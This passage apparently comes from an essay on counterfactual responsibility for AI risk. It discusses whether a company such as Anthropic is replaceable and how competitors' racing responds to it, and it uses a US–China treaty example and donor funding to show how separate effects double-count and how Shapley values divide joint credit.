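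The same reasoning applies to companies. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, so he treats a paused American company as at least partly replaceable. How soon a replacement would appear depends partly on how quickly others would rediscover the company's ideas. But a replaceable company can still be important, because its replacement may take different precautions or share its technology with different people.

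Anthropic's competitors might also behave differently without it. thezvi argues that Anthropic's race towards superintelligence encourages other companies to race, while its safety practices may encourage them to be more careful. A calculation that removes Anthropic but assumes every rival would continue at its present speed would omit both effects.

A company that excuses its contribution to AI's risks by saying another company would have done the same has to apply that standard to its contribution to the benefits. If another company would have released an equally capable model a month later, the first company brought forward both the harm and the good by a month.

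### When separate effects add up to too much

In the treaty example, suppose the agreement needs both the United States and China, and no other country can replace either. If the United States refuses to sign, the risk of catastrophe stays at 12.5% instead of falling to 6.25%, so its signature lowers the risk by 6.25 percentage points. The same calculation gives the same effect for China's signature. Adding the two effects gives 12.5 points, which would mean that the treaty eliminated the risk, although it only halves it.

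Each separate figure is correct, but both countries are counting the same reduction. Write v(A, B) for the effect of two actors together, and v(A) and v(B) for the effect of each alone, measured against having neither. With the other actor in place, A adds v(A, B) − v(B), and B adds v(A, B) − v(A). The sum of these separate effects exceeds the joint effect by:

v(A, B) − v(A) − v(B)

For the treaty this is 6.25 − 0 − 0, or 6.25 points. The separate effects can also add up to too little. If two companies would each build the same dangerous model regardless of what the other did, removing only one would change nothing. Each company's separate effect is therefore zero, even though together they cause all of the harm.

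The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides a joint effect into shares that always add up to the total. Each actor's share is the average of what it adds across every order in which the actors could join. Whichever country signs the treaty first adds nothing and the second adds 6.25 points, so each country gets credit for 3.125 points. Each of the two companies gets half the blame.

These shares are a reasonable way to divide credit afterwards but a poor guide to decisions. If China has already committed to the treaty, an American signature prevents the full 6.25 points, and the United States should compare that with what it would give up by signing. If neither country has committed, they should compare the joint benefit with what they would give up between them. The same applies to donors. If a safety project worth $100 million needs two funders, each might count the whole benefit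 and think $80 million worth paying, but together they would pay $160 million.
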